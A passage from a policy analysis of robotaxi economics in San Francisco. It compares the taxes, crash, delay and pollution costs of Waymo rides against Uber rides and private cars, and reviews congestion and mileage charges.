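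Electric rides also paid 1.5 percent until the end of 2024. Some descriptions, including Smith and Wansley's article and an SFCTA page, still include that discount. On Waymo's average winter fare of $19.69, using the old rate would understate the tax by 34 cents. State law allows the city to offer a lower electric rate again (California Legislature's *Public Utilities Code section 5446*), so an analyst should check the rate for the date of the ride.

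Ride-hailing companies must also collect five cents a trip for a state fund that supports accessible transportation, according to Smith and Wansley. They explain that robotaxi companies don't meet the legal definition of a ride-hailing company, because they don't connect passengers with drivers. So Waymo presumably doesn't owe the fee.

Abdelhalim estimates in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* that gasoline SUVs getting 22 miles per gallon would have paid over $2.7 million in federal and state fuel taxes on the 66.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in California in 2025. That works out to about 89 cents a gallon. At that rate, an Uber that gets 25.5 miles per gallon and drives six miles to provide a four-mile ride would pay 21 cents in fuel tax.

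The table uses the average fares from Obi's winter survey and assumes that they exclude the city's tax.

| Charge per ride | Robotaxi | Gasoline Uber | Electric Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| City tax, 3.25% of the fare | $0.64 | $0.57 | $0.57 |
| State access fee | none | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Fuel taxes | none | $0.21 | none |
| Total | $0.64 | $0.83 | $0.62 |

A trip within San Francisco involves no airport fee or bridge toll, but a driver who crosses the Bay Bridge to get to work pays a toll that should be spread over the whole day's rides. An annual fee on electric cars would add little to the cost of a robotaxi ride. Abdelhalim estimates that each Waymo car in California drove about 46,675 miles in 2025, so even a fee of $200 a year would come to 0.4 cents a mile, or three cents a ride.

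Abdelhalim also argues that robotaxis avoid paying for parking. He estimates that Waymo's cars spent 3.5 million hours between rides in 2025, and that parking them at downtown rates would have cost $17 million to $27 million. That is $1.46 to $2.31 for an average wait of 18 minutes, more than all the charges in the table. But he assumes that none of the waiting was in designated parking spaces, whereas the Hunter College researchers estimated that the cars were parked for 58 percent of their empty time. Many Uber drivers also wait without paying. In any case, the unpaid fee is a transfer, and the cost to society is that someone else who wanted the space couldn't use it.

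### How much of the harm the charges would cover

The next table compares these payments with the harm from a four-mile ride, using the earlier estimates for crashes, delay and pollution. The crash figures come from Waymo's data, carbon dioxide is valued at $250 a ton, and the middle row uses the lower estimate for weekday delay in busy parts of the city, 80 cents a mile.

| Time | Harm from robotaxi | Share its taxes would cover | Harm from gasoline Uber | Share its taxes would cover |
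|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | $0.99 | 65% | $5.31 | 16% |
| Busy weekday | $6.72 | 10% | $9.95 | 8% |
| Rush hour, all miles on crowded streets | $16.56 | 4% | $17.93 | 5% |

With the insurance institute's smaller crash figure, the Uber's taxes would cover 29 percent of its harm at midnight. With either figure, taxes come much closer to covering the robotaxi's harm at night than the Uber's, and at rush hour they cover only a small part of the harm from either service.

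A tax on the fare is poorly matched to the harm a ride causes. Smith and Wansley expect the tax to rise with miles traveled and with demand, and it partly does, because longer rides and surge pricing raise fares. But if the fare doubles at rush hour, the tax on a Waymo ride rises by only 64 cents, while the delay the ride causes costs about 80 times as much as at midnight. The tax also doesn't depend on empty miles, so Waymo owed nothing extra when its empty miles per ride rose by over 40 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

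Private cars don't pay the tax at all, which Smith and Wansley criticize because it favors driving oneself.

### New York's congestion charge

New York's congestion charge depends on where a vehicle drives and, for most vehicles, when. Since January 5, 2025, cars entering Manhattan at or below 60th Street have paid $9 between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays or 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekends, and $2.25 at other times (CBS News). Cars that stay on the highways along the two rivers are exempt, according to New York City's *MTA Congestion Pricing Toll to Go into Effect January 5, 2025* (2024).

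Licensed taxis and ride-hailing cars can pay by the trip instead. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which collects the toll, sets the rate at $1.50 for a ride with a large app company and 75 cents for a yellow taxi (MTA's *Taxis and For-Hire Vehicles*). The passenger pays it on every trip to, from, within or through the zone. Six app rides raise $9, as much as one private car pays at the daytime rate. If robotaxis paid the $9 daily toll instead, a car that gave 20 rides a day would pay 45 cents per ride.

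The per-trip rate has some of the same weaknesses as San Francisco's tax. It is the same for half a mile as for three miles, and unlike the toll on private cars, it doesn't fall at night. At San Francisco's rush-hour figure of $2.13 a mile, a private car driving four miles in the zone would cause $8.52 of delay, close to the $9 toll. An Uber driving three miles there for one ride would cause $6.39 of delay, over four times its charge.

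Researchers agree that the program as a whole has reduced congestion but disagree on how much. Cook and colleagues found that speeds in the zone rose by about 10 percent. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) cites an increase of about 15 percent, along with a 2 to 3 percent fall in carbon dioxide emissions per kilometer.

*Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (Prajapati, 2026) estimates a much larger effect on traffic. It compares hourly vehicle counts on streets in the zone with counts farther north in Manhattan, before and after the toll began, and estimates that the toll cut traffic at the counted locations by 40 to 45 percent. This is probably too high for the zone as a whole. If some drivers avoided the toll by using streets to the north, they added traffic to the comparison streets, which would inflate the estimate. Under the delay formula used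 earlier, a 40 percent fall in traffic would also remove 87 percent of the delay, which is hard to reconcile with speeds rising by only 10 to 15 percent.

Prajapati also found 25 percent more traffic on the East River bridges, which suggests that some drivers changed routes. But Cook and colleagues found that roads outside the zone got faster. None of these results isolates the effect of the $1.50 charge, so they are better evidence for charging all traffic than for charging taxi rides alone.

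### Charging by the mile

A charge on every vehicle mile covers the empty miles that a fare tax misses. In May 2026 three members of Washington, D.C.'s council proposed such a charge in the *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026*. Robotaxi companies would have paid 15 cents for each mile their cars drove, with or without a passenger. Charles Allen, who introduced the bill, said the charge would encourage them to reduce empty driving and roundabout routes. After administrative costs, half the money would have gone to transit and half to training ride-hailing drivers who had lost work or might lose it.

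The tax would be $1.11 for the four-mile ride that takes 7.4 miles of driving. Based on the earlier guesses, it would increase Waymo's share of an empty mile's full cost from about a third to 60 percent.

By San Francisco's figures, a robotaxi's crashes, delay and pollution cost others about 13 or 14 cents a mile at midnight, so a charge of 15 cents a mile would be about right. At rush hour on crowded streets, they cost others $2.24 a mile, and the same charge would recover less than a tenth of that.

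The original bill's fixed fees would have cost more per ride than the mileage tax. A company would have had to pay $1 million to apply and $5 million for a three-year permit, and could have run only 200 cars at first. If each of those cars gave 20 rides a day for three years, the fees would come to $1.37 a ride. A fixed fee gives a company no reason to drive fewer miles or avoid busy streets, and it is hardest on small competitors.

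The charge could instead apply only to empty miles, at about 33 cents each to raise the same $1.11. But an empty mile and an occupied one impose similar costs on other people, as the Hunter College report notes in Streetsblog. Charging only for empty miles could also encourage a company to fill its cars with discounted rides for people who would have walked, which adds traffic. Under a charge on all miles, the company still saves money by cutting empty ones.

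Smith and Wansley doubt that Americans would accept having their cars tracked continuously so that a charge could vary with demand. They prefer combining congestion charges in city centers, variable tolls on major roads and bottlenecks, and market prices for parking. These charges could match the harm fairly closely without a government device in every car.

### Whom to charge

Smith and Wansley would charge all forms of travel for their external costs if possible. If not, they would charge all motor vehicles, then only fleets, then only automated vehicles, in that order of preference. They would charge robotaxis alone only as a last resort, because doing so pushes people toward other cars that may do more harm.

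The table gives the change in harm to other people when a four-mile robotaxi ride moves to a gasoline Uber.

| Time | With Waymo's crash data | With the institute's crash data |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight | $4.31 more | $1.85 more |
| Rush hour | $1.37 more | $1.09 less |

At midnight, when the robotaxi's safety matters most, a charge on robotaxis alone could easily do more harm than good. Harm falls by 99 cents if a rider walks instead, but it rises if the rider takes an Uber. If everyone who gave up robotaxis either walked or took an Uber, total harm would rise if more than about 19 percent of them took an Uber, or 35 percent with the institute's data. At rush hour on crowded streets, moving riders to an Uber could reduce harm, because the Uber drives fewer miles.

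The Institute for Progress' *Testimony* (2026) on the Washington bill makes a similar objection. It supports allowing robotaxis but asks for the same mileage tax on human-driven ride-hailing. It notes that the District's gasoline tax comes to about 1.4 cents a mile, less than a tenth of the proposed charge. Equal rates would be fairer, but they would not match the harm. At 15 cents a mile, the tax would be $1.11 for the robotaxi's 7.4 miles and 90 cents for the Uber's six. At midnight the gasoline Uber causes about 88 cents of harm a mile, based on Waymo's crash data, so its rate should be several times the robotaxi's.

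A city may still have to start with the vehicles it can most easily charge. Abdelhalim calls robotaxi fleets an ideal first case for a mileage charge, because companies manage the cars centrally and already report their miles. Smith and Wansley partly agree. They think fleets can handle complicated rules better than individual owners can, and that new requirements will become harder to impose as robotaxis become popular. They suggest that as a form of travel gains market share, it should pay for a larger share of the harm it causes. That would limit the early disadvantage to robotaxis, although their crashes and delays cost other people just as much per mile while the fleet is small.

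Washington's experience suggests that charging even a few fleets can be politically difficult. On November 9, Allen's revised bill halved the mileage charge to 7.5 cents, or 56 cents for the four-mile ride, and replaced the $5 million permit with a charge of $750 per vehicle (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). A council committee voted the bill down three days later (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). The mileage charge wasn't necessarily the reason, since the bill also capped robotaxis at 800 citywide and gave ride-hailing drivers the right to bargain collectively.

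California is considering a broader charge based on mileage. In January 2026 the State Assembly passed AB 1421, which would continue the state's mileage-charge study and pilot until 2035 without creating a fee (NC Pipeline). *Is a mileage tax coming to California?* (Levikow, 2026) mentions possible rates of 6 to 9 cents a mile. At those rates, the robotaxi would pay 44 to 67 cents for the four-mile ride and the Uber would pay 36 to 54 cents. If the fee replaced fuel tax, the gasoline Uber would no longer pay 21 cents in fuel tax.

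Oregon has a voluntary mileage program, which was due to charge 2.3 cents a mile from January 2026 (American Energy Alliance (2026)). A state bill would make it compulsory for electric cars and hybrids, according to the Reason Foundation's *Oregon advances per-mile road fees to replace gas taxes*. Such programs are mainly meant to replace lost fuel-tax revenue. Their rates can be well above the cost of a car's wear on the road and still far below the cost of its crashes or the rush-hour delay it causes.

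For rare events such as blocking an ambulance, a fine works better than a mileage charge because it applies only to the company that caused the harm. In July 2026 a San Francisco supervisor proposed fines for robotaxis that interfere with emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). If the city detects half of these cases, the fine must be twice the average harm to give companies the right incentive.

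## A worked calculation for a San Francisco ride

The example ride is a four-mile trip within San Francisco on a busy weekday, with one passenger. As before, the robotaxi drives 7.4 miles in total to provide the ride, a gasoline Uber drives six, and the passenger's own car would drive four.

### Starting from fares

In Obi's spring survey, the average Waymo fare was about $4.89 higher than the average Uber fare. If fares equaled costs, a Waymo ride would have to do about $4.89 less harm to other people than an Uber ride to have the same social cost.

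The amount per mile depends on the length of the ride. Dividing the average Waymo fare by the $9.58 a mile that Social Capital reports gives a ride of 2.4 miles. Abdelhalim found that the car has a passenger for 54 percent of its miles, so it drives about 4.5 miles for that ride. If Ubers drive the same share of their miles without a passenger, the robotaxi must save other people $1.09 for each vehicle mile.

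But short rides raise that average price per mile, so 2.4 miles is probably too short. The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* puts the average California ride at 3.9 miles in June 2026. A ride of that length takes 7.3 miles of driving, which lowers the required saving to 67 cents a mile.

The earlier estimates from Waymo's data put the crash saving at 25 to 67 cents a mile. The midpoint is 46 cents, and lower pollution adds about eight, for a total of about 54 cents. Delay adds nothing if both cars drive the same distance. If the fare is the only cost to the rider that is counted, this saving is too small to offset the robotaxi's higher fare on either the shorter or the longer ride. At the top of the range, the total saving is about 75 cents a mile, which is enough for the longer ride but not the shorter one.

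### Replacing fares with costs

The central estimate for the robotaxi is the earlier figure of $16 a ride, which assumes a $100,000 car and 20 rides a day. FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026) also uses about 20 rides a day, but it puts the cost of a fully equipped Jaguar at $150,000 to $200,000. The high estimate is $23.78 a ride, which assumes a $200,000 car that gives 16 rides a day.

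The low value comes from the bank Morgan Stanley, which estimates that Waymo's cost is $1.43 a mile now and will be $0.99 by 2028, according to Molla's *Where Morgan Stanley thinks autonomous taxis will be in 2032*. At $1.43 a mile, 7.4 miles of driving costs $10.58. Molla does not say whether the bank counts all miles or only those with a passenger. If it counts only miles with a passenger, the ride costs $5.72.

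At the other extreme, McKinsey's *Getting on board with shared autonomous mobility* estimates $8.20 per vehicle mile for a city with 1,000 cars, or about $61 for this ride. The vehicle accounts for only $1.64 of the $8.20, local operations for $4.14 and global deployment for $2.40. The last two categories include launches, testing and adapting the software to each city. A comparison of established services should exclude much of that spending, so the table does too. Alphabet's accounts don't rule out a figure this high. At $8.20 a mile, Waymo's driving between April and June 2026 would have cost about $416 million, which is less than the $1.8 billion that Alphabet's Other Bets division lost that quarter.

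Waymo's newer car, the Ojai, should reduce the cost, but probably by less than FutureSearch suggests. FutureSearch calculates that an Ojai could pay for itself in three or four months at $32,000, but that price excludes the sensors and computers Waymo adds. FutureSearch also cites import duties of about 127 percent. If they apply to the full $32,000, they add about $41,000 to each car, or $1.47 a ride at 20 rides a day. These duties are a tax, so they don't add to the social cost.

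If the Uber drives six miles instead of the seven assumed earlier, its central cost is $15.43 before taxes. Quartz's *Autonomous vehicles disrupt rideshare economy* reports S&P Global's median of $3.25 a mile for human-driven rides, which gives a low value of $13 for four miles, including taxes. If Gridwise's median platform fee of $1.64 covered everything the platform spends on a ride, the Uber would cost a similar amount, about $13.28 before the city's tax.

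At Social Capital's $1.10 a mile, the ride costs $4.40 in a private car. Someone who would own the car anyway might spend only 84 cents, based on the federal medical mileage rate. The high value adds $7.70 for parking, which is half the price of two hours downtown, assuming the other half is counted toward the trip home.

The central estimate of crash harm uses Waymo's data and an external share halfway between the earlier limits of 15 and 40 percent. With these inputs, human drivers cause 52 cents of uncompensated harm a mile and robotaxis cause 5.5 cents. The central estimate for delay is 80 cents a mile, compared with 2.6 cents at midnight and $2.13 at rush hour. The table gives central values, with low and high values in parentheses.

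| Dollars per ride | Robotaxi | Gasoline Uber | Private car | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private cost, including taxes | 16.64 (11.22–24.42) | 16.26 (13.00–17.64) | 4.40 (0.84–12.10) | Central: earlier cost estimates, Social Capital. Low: Molla, Quartz, federal medical rate. High: FutureSearch, business rate in *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge*, downtown parking rates |
| Less taxes | −0.64 | −0.83 | −0.16 | City tax on the fares in Axios, state access fee, fuel taxes |
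| Crashes | 0.41 (0.22–0.59) | 3.09 (0.77–4.50) | 2.06 (0.51–3.00) | Central and high: Waymo. Low: the insurance institute. Values from USDOT |
| Delay | 5.92 (0.19–15.76) | 4.80 (0.16–12.78) | 3.20 (0.10–8.52) | County traffic data, USDOT's value of time |
| Pollution, noise and road wear | 0.21 (0.09–0.36) | 0.65 (0.24–0.65) | 0.62 (0.31–0.62) | USDOT, Caltrans; Carroll for the private car's cold start |
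| Rare failures | 0.36 (0.02–3.03) | 0 | 0 | Earlier guesses for power cuts, blocked ambulances and fleet-wide faults |
| Social cost, central | 22.90 | 23.97 | 10.12 | |

In total, the robotaxi costs $1.07 less than the Uber and $12.78 more than the private car. Compared with the Uber, it costs 57 cents more to provide and causes $1.12 more in delays, and rare failures add 36 cents. Fewer crashes save $2.68 and lower pollution saves 44 cents. Using the $4.89 fare gap instead of the 57-cent cost gap would reverse the result, making the robotaxi $3.25 more expensive than the Uber.

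Subtracting the Uber's high total from the robotaxi's low one would exaggerate the uncertainty. An hour of delay has the same value whichever car causes it, so the two rides' delay costs rise and fall together, as do their crash costs.

The total leaves out the earlier guesses of 19 cents a ride for displaced drivers' time without work and 46 cents for filming people on the street. Including both would reduce the robotaxi's advantage to 42 cents.

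The rider's own gains and losses also go on a separate line. Waiting longer for a Waymo costs the rider about $1.04. If riders bear a fifth of the crash harm that human drivers cause, which is a guess, the safer ride is worth about $1.34 to them, so the two amounts nearly cancel.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. A negative result means the robotaxi is cheaper than the Uber. The rows run from the largest effect to the smallest.

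| Input | Values tested | Robotaxi minus Uber | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the robotaxi | $50,000 to $200,000 | −$2.87 to +$2.56 | about $130,000 |
| Paid trips per car per day | 16 to 24 | +$2.18 to −$3.24 | 18.5 |
| Cost of the Uber ride before taxes | $12.17 to $16.81 | +$2.19 to −$2.45 | $14.36 |
| Share of rides that replace no car trip | 0 to 19% | −$1.07 to +$3.48 | 4.5% |
| Crash harm to others by human drivers, per mile | 13 to 75 cents | +$1.07 to −$2.30 | 31 cents |
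| Delay to others per mile (hour of day) | 2.6 cents to $2.13 | −$2.15 to +$0.79 | $1.56 |
| Value of a statistical life | $8.5 million to $19.9 million | −$0.13 to −$2.01 | $7.7 million |
| Robotaxi's reduction in crash harm per mile | 47% to 95% | +$0.55 to −$1.29 | 61% |
| Share of robotaxi miles with a passenger | 52% to 59% | −$0.74 to −$1.78 | 48% |
| Carbon dioxide, per metric ton | $53 to $250 | −$0.78 to −$1.07 | none |

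The three inputs with the largest effects are all private costs. What Waymo pays for a car and how many rides it gets from it can change the result more than the value of a statistical life can, even though public debate about robotaxis is mostly about safety and traffic. At FutureSearch's prices for the Jaguar, the robotaxi ride has a higher total cost than the human-driven one, but at Social Capital's prices of $75,000 to $120,000, its total cost is lower.

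The number of trips per car partly depends on whether human drivers stay in the market. *Shared Roadways* (Truslow and Higgins, 2026) cites modeling in which robotaxis usually don't replace human drivers completely, even when robotaxis have a lower total cost. A fleet that leaves the Friday-night peak to human drivers might average 24 trips per car per day, while one that had to cover the peak would average fewer.

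The 4.5 percent break-even share for rides that replace no car trip is strict because it ignores what those riders gain. If they value the ride at its $16 private cost, each ride's net loss is the $6.90 of harm to other people, and the break-even share rises to 13 percent. In the earlier mix of alternatives, where half of robotaxi rides replaced ride-hailing, 19 percent replaced no car trip, so the robotaxi fails both tests.

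The crash result also assumes that Uber drivers crash as often as other drivers. If they did 35 percent less harm per mile, the robotaxi's advantage would disappear. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reports that Waymo's national rate of crashes with a death or serious injury is one and a half times that of New York's for-hire fleet. That is hard to believe if Waymo's own count of three such crashes in 271.3 million miles is right. New York's for-hire cars would then have one about every 136 million miles, while human drivers in the insurance institute's four urban areas had a fatal crash every 45 million. Open Plans may have counted the two fleets' crashes differently, and it acknowledges that Waymo has driven too few miles for a firm conclusion.

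Researchers disagree about the cost of delay enough to change the answer. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) uses a British estimate that each additional vehicle-kilometer on main London roads costs other people £0.81 in congestion. That is about $1.76 a mile at $1.35 to the pound, which is above the break-even. The same source gives a combined cost of only £0.03 per kilometer, or 6.5 cents a mile, for crashes, air pollution, noise and road wear. With both London figures, the robotaxi would be at least $3 more expensive than the Uber, even if it never crashed. But Hall describes a review of many studies that found an average effect of ride-hailing on congestion close to zero. With no delay cost, the robotaxi would be $2.19 cheaper.

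Empty miles have a surprisingly small effect because the calculation varies them only for the robotaxi and only over a narrow range. If Uber drivers have no passenger for 41 percent of their miles instead of a third, the robotaxi's advantage grows to about $2.50.

Several inputs could be wrong at once. For a fixed hour and baseline, their combined uncertainty is about $5 in either direction. To get this figure, we square half of each tested range, add the squares and take the square root. This method assumes that the errors are independent and that the ranges are about equally likely to contain the true values. The central estimate of the advantage, $1.07, is therefore too small to establish which ride is cheaper.

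### A ride where the robotaxi wins and one where it loses

Fixing the hour removes one large source of variation.

| Social cost per ride | Robotaxi | Gasoline Uber | Private car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | $17.17 | $19.33 | $7.02 |
| Busy weekday | $22.90 | $23.97 | $10.12 |
| Rush hour, all miles on crowded streets | $32.74 | $31.95 | $15.44 |

The robotaxi compares best late at night. Someone leaving a bar at midnight who would otherwise take an Uber saves society $2.16 by taking a Waymo. If the Waymo would otherwise have sat idle, the extra ride costs about $3 to provide, and the saving rises to about $15. The robotaxi also costs society less than the passenger driving their own car if the passenger is drunk enough to cause about six times the usual crash harm.

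Suppose someone downtown at 5:30 p.m. takes a Waymo instead of a bus that would run anyway. The ride costs society $32.74, nearly half of it in delay to other people. If the rider would pay $24 to avoid the bus, society is worse off by almost $9.

A sober driver's own car is cheaper than the robotaxi at every hour in the table, mostly because nobody has to be paid to drive it and it drives no empty miles. Paying for downtown parking reduces the weekday gap from $12.78 to $5.08. Being driven might be worth the remaining $5.08 to a passenger who dislikes driving or wants to work on the way.

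### Earlier attempts at a full account

The closest earlier calculation is *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis*, a 2018 study by Isaac Freedman, Ellen Kim and Peter Muennig in *Injury Epidemiology*. It compared the costs and health effects of driverless and human-driven cars over a car's life. The researchers simulated 10,000 pairs of drivers with ages typical of American drivers. Each year a simulated person could have a minor crash, suffer a severe injury or die, with probabilities that depended on the type of car.

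Google's driverless cars had been in 14 crashes over 2.1 million miles, with an engineer aboard who could take over. The company's simulations suggested there would have been seven more without the engineer. These crashes were too few to measure injuries directly, so the researchers estimated injuries from the collision speeds.

They measured health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Over its life, a driverless taxi cost $447,667 and a human-driven one $570,032, and the driverless taxi gained 0.08 QALYs. At the study's threshold of $140,000 per QALY, the health gain was worth about $11,200, less than a tenth of the $122,365 cost saving. Its conclusion therefore depended much more on the driver's salary than on safety. The ranges also overlapped heavily, at $306,000 to $635,000 for the driverless taxi and $223,000 to $1.2 million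 for the human-driven one. (The paper describes the human-driven taxi as 34 percent more expensive, but its own totals give 27 percent.)

The next table compares the study's main inputs with later data. The reductions in the 2018 column come from multiplying the study's probability of a crash by its probability of each outcome.

| Input | 2018 study | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury crashes | 89% fewer | 82% fewer with any injury (Waymo) |
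| Severe injury crashes | 57% fewer | 95% fewer with serious injury or death (Waymo) |
| Fatal crashes | 98% fewer | too few miles to know |
| Price of a driverless car | $183,666 | $75,000 to $120,000 (Social Capital); $150,000 to $200,000 for the Jaguar (FutureSearch) |
| Miles per car per year | 14,133 | about 47,000 in California in 2025 |
| Extra driving by taxis | fuel cost offset by easier parking | 46% of miles empty (Abdelhalim) |

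The study's injury estimates have proved surprisingly accurate given that it had only 14 crashes, though the one for severe injuries was too conservative. Its economic inputs have proved less accurate. The study assumed that driverless taxis last as long as ordinary cars, that each costs $150,000 more than a human-driven one, and that a driver earns $27,760 a year. If robotaxis wear out in five years, saving one driver's pay recovers only $138,800 of the extra cost. But a robotaxi that works day and night may replace two or three drivers' shifts, which would restore the saving.

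The study also counts health effects only for the person in the car. It puts no price on congestion and leaves the effects on traffic and transit to future research.

Nunes and Hernandez (2020), in *Autonomous taxis & public health*, asked whether robotaxis could become cheap enough to deliver their health benefits. Their lowest estimate for a robotaxi, $1.58 a mile, was $1.06 more than their figure for owning an older car, according to The Truth About Cars' *Study Says Autonomous Taxis Will Cost Users More Than Car Ownership* (2020). Over four miles the gap is $4.24, while the central estimate of the crash saving compared with a private car is only $1.65, so the robotaxi would still cost more with that saving included.

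Ward and colleagues estimated the external costs of human-driven ride-hailing in more detail than either study, but did not estimate the private cost. Their estimates are far below those in the table above. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much Rideshares Are Costing the Planet* gives about $1 a trip for congestion, crashes and noise, compared with 60 cents for a private car, and another eight cents a ride-hailing trip for greenhouse gases. The *TNC Policy Guide* attributes 45 cents a trip to the extra driving. The central estimate here for a weekday Uber is higher, at $8.54, largely because it uses the cost of delay on busy San Francisco streets and includes more of the harm from crashes. If an Uber trip does only $1.08 of harm, a robotaxi that did none could justify at most $1.08 of extra private cost.

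No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to combine a robotaxi's private cost, crashes, delay and pollution for the same ride. *Optimal Urban Transportation Policy* (Almagro, Barbieri and colleagues, 2024, revised July 2026) comes close in method. It calculates the best transit fares, bus and train frequencies and road prices for Chicago, given congestion, environmental harm and a limited city budget. It doesn't cover robotaxis, but a similar model could show how travelers would move between buses, cars and robotaxis as prices change, which a calculation for a single ride cannot.

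### A checklist for judging someone else's calculation

- Find the trip, the hour and the baseline. A result for "a robotaxi ride" in general could describe either the midnight trip from the bar or the rush-hour trip that replaced a bus.
- See whether the author used fares as costs. For the ride above, that mistake shifts the result by $4.32.
- Ask which miles a cost per mile refers to. Morgan Stanley's $1.43 could mean $5.72 or $10.58 for the same ride.
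- Compare the assumed trips per car and the price of the car with a fleet that exists.
- Check that the crash rates cover similar roads and similar severity, and that the author multiplied them by all the miles each car drives.
- Look for benefits that don't come from automation. Smith and Wansley point out that the average American car is over 12 years old, so moving trips into newer ordinary cars could by itself prevent many crashes. Electric motors raise the same problem for pollution.
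- Make sure that insured losses appear only once and that taxes don't appear as costs.
- Ask how many rides replaced a walk, a bus trip or no trip, and where that number came from.
- Change the least certain private cost by a quarter. If the answer reverses and the author didn't mention that it could, be suspicious of the rest.
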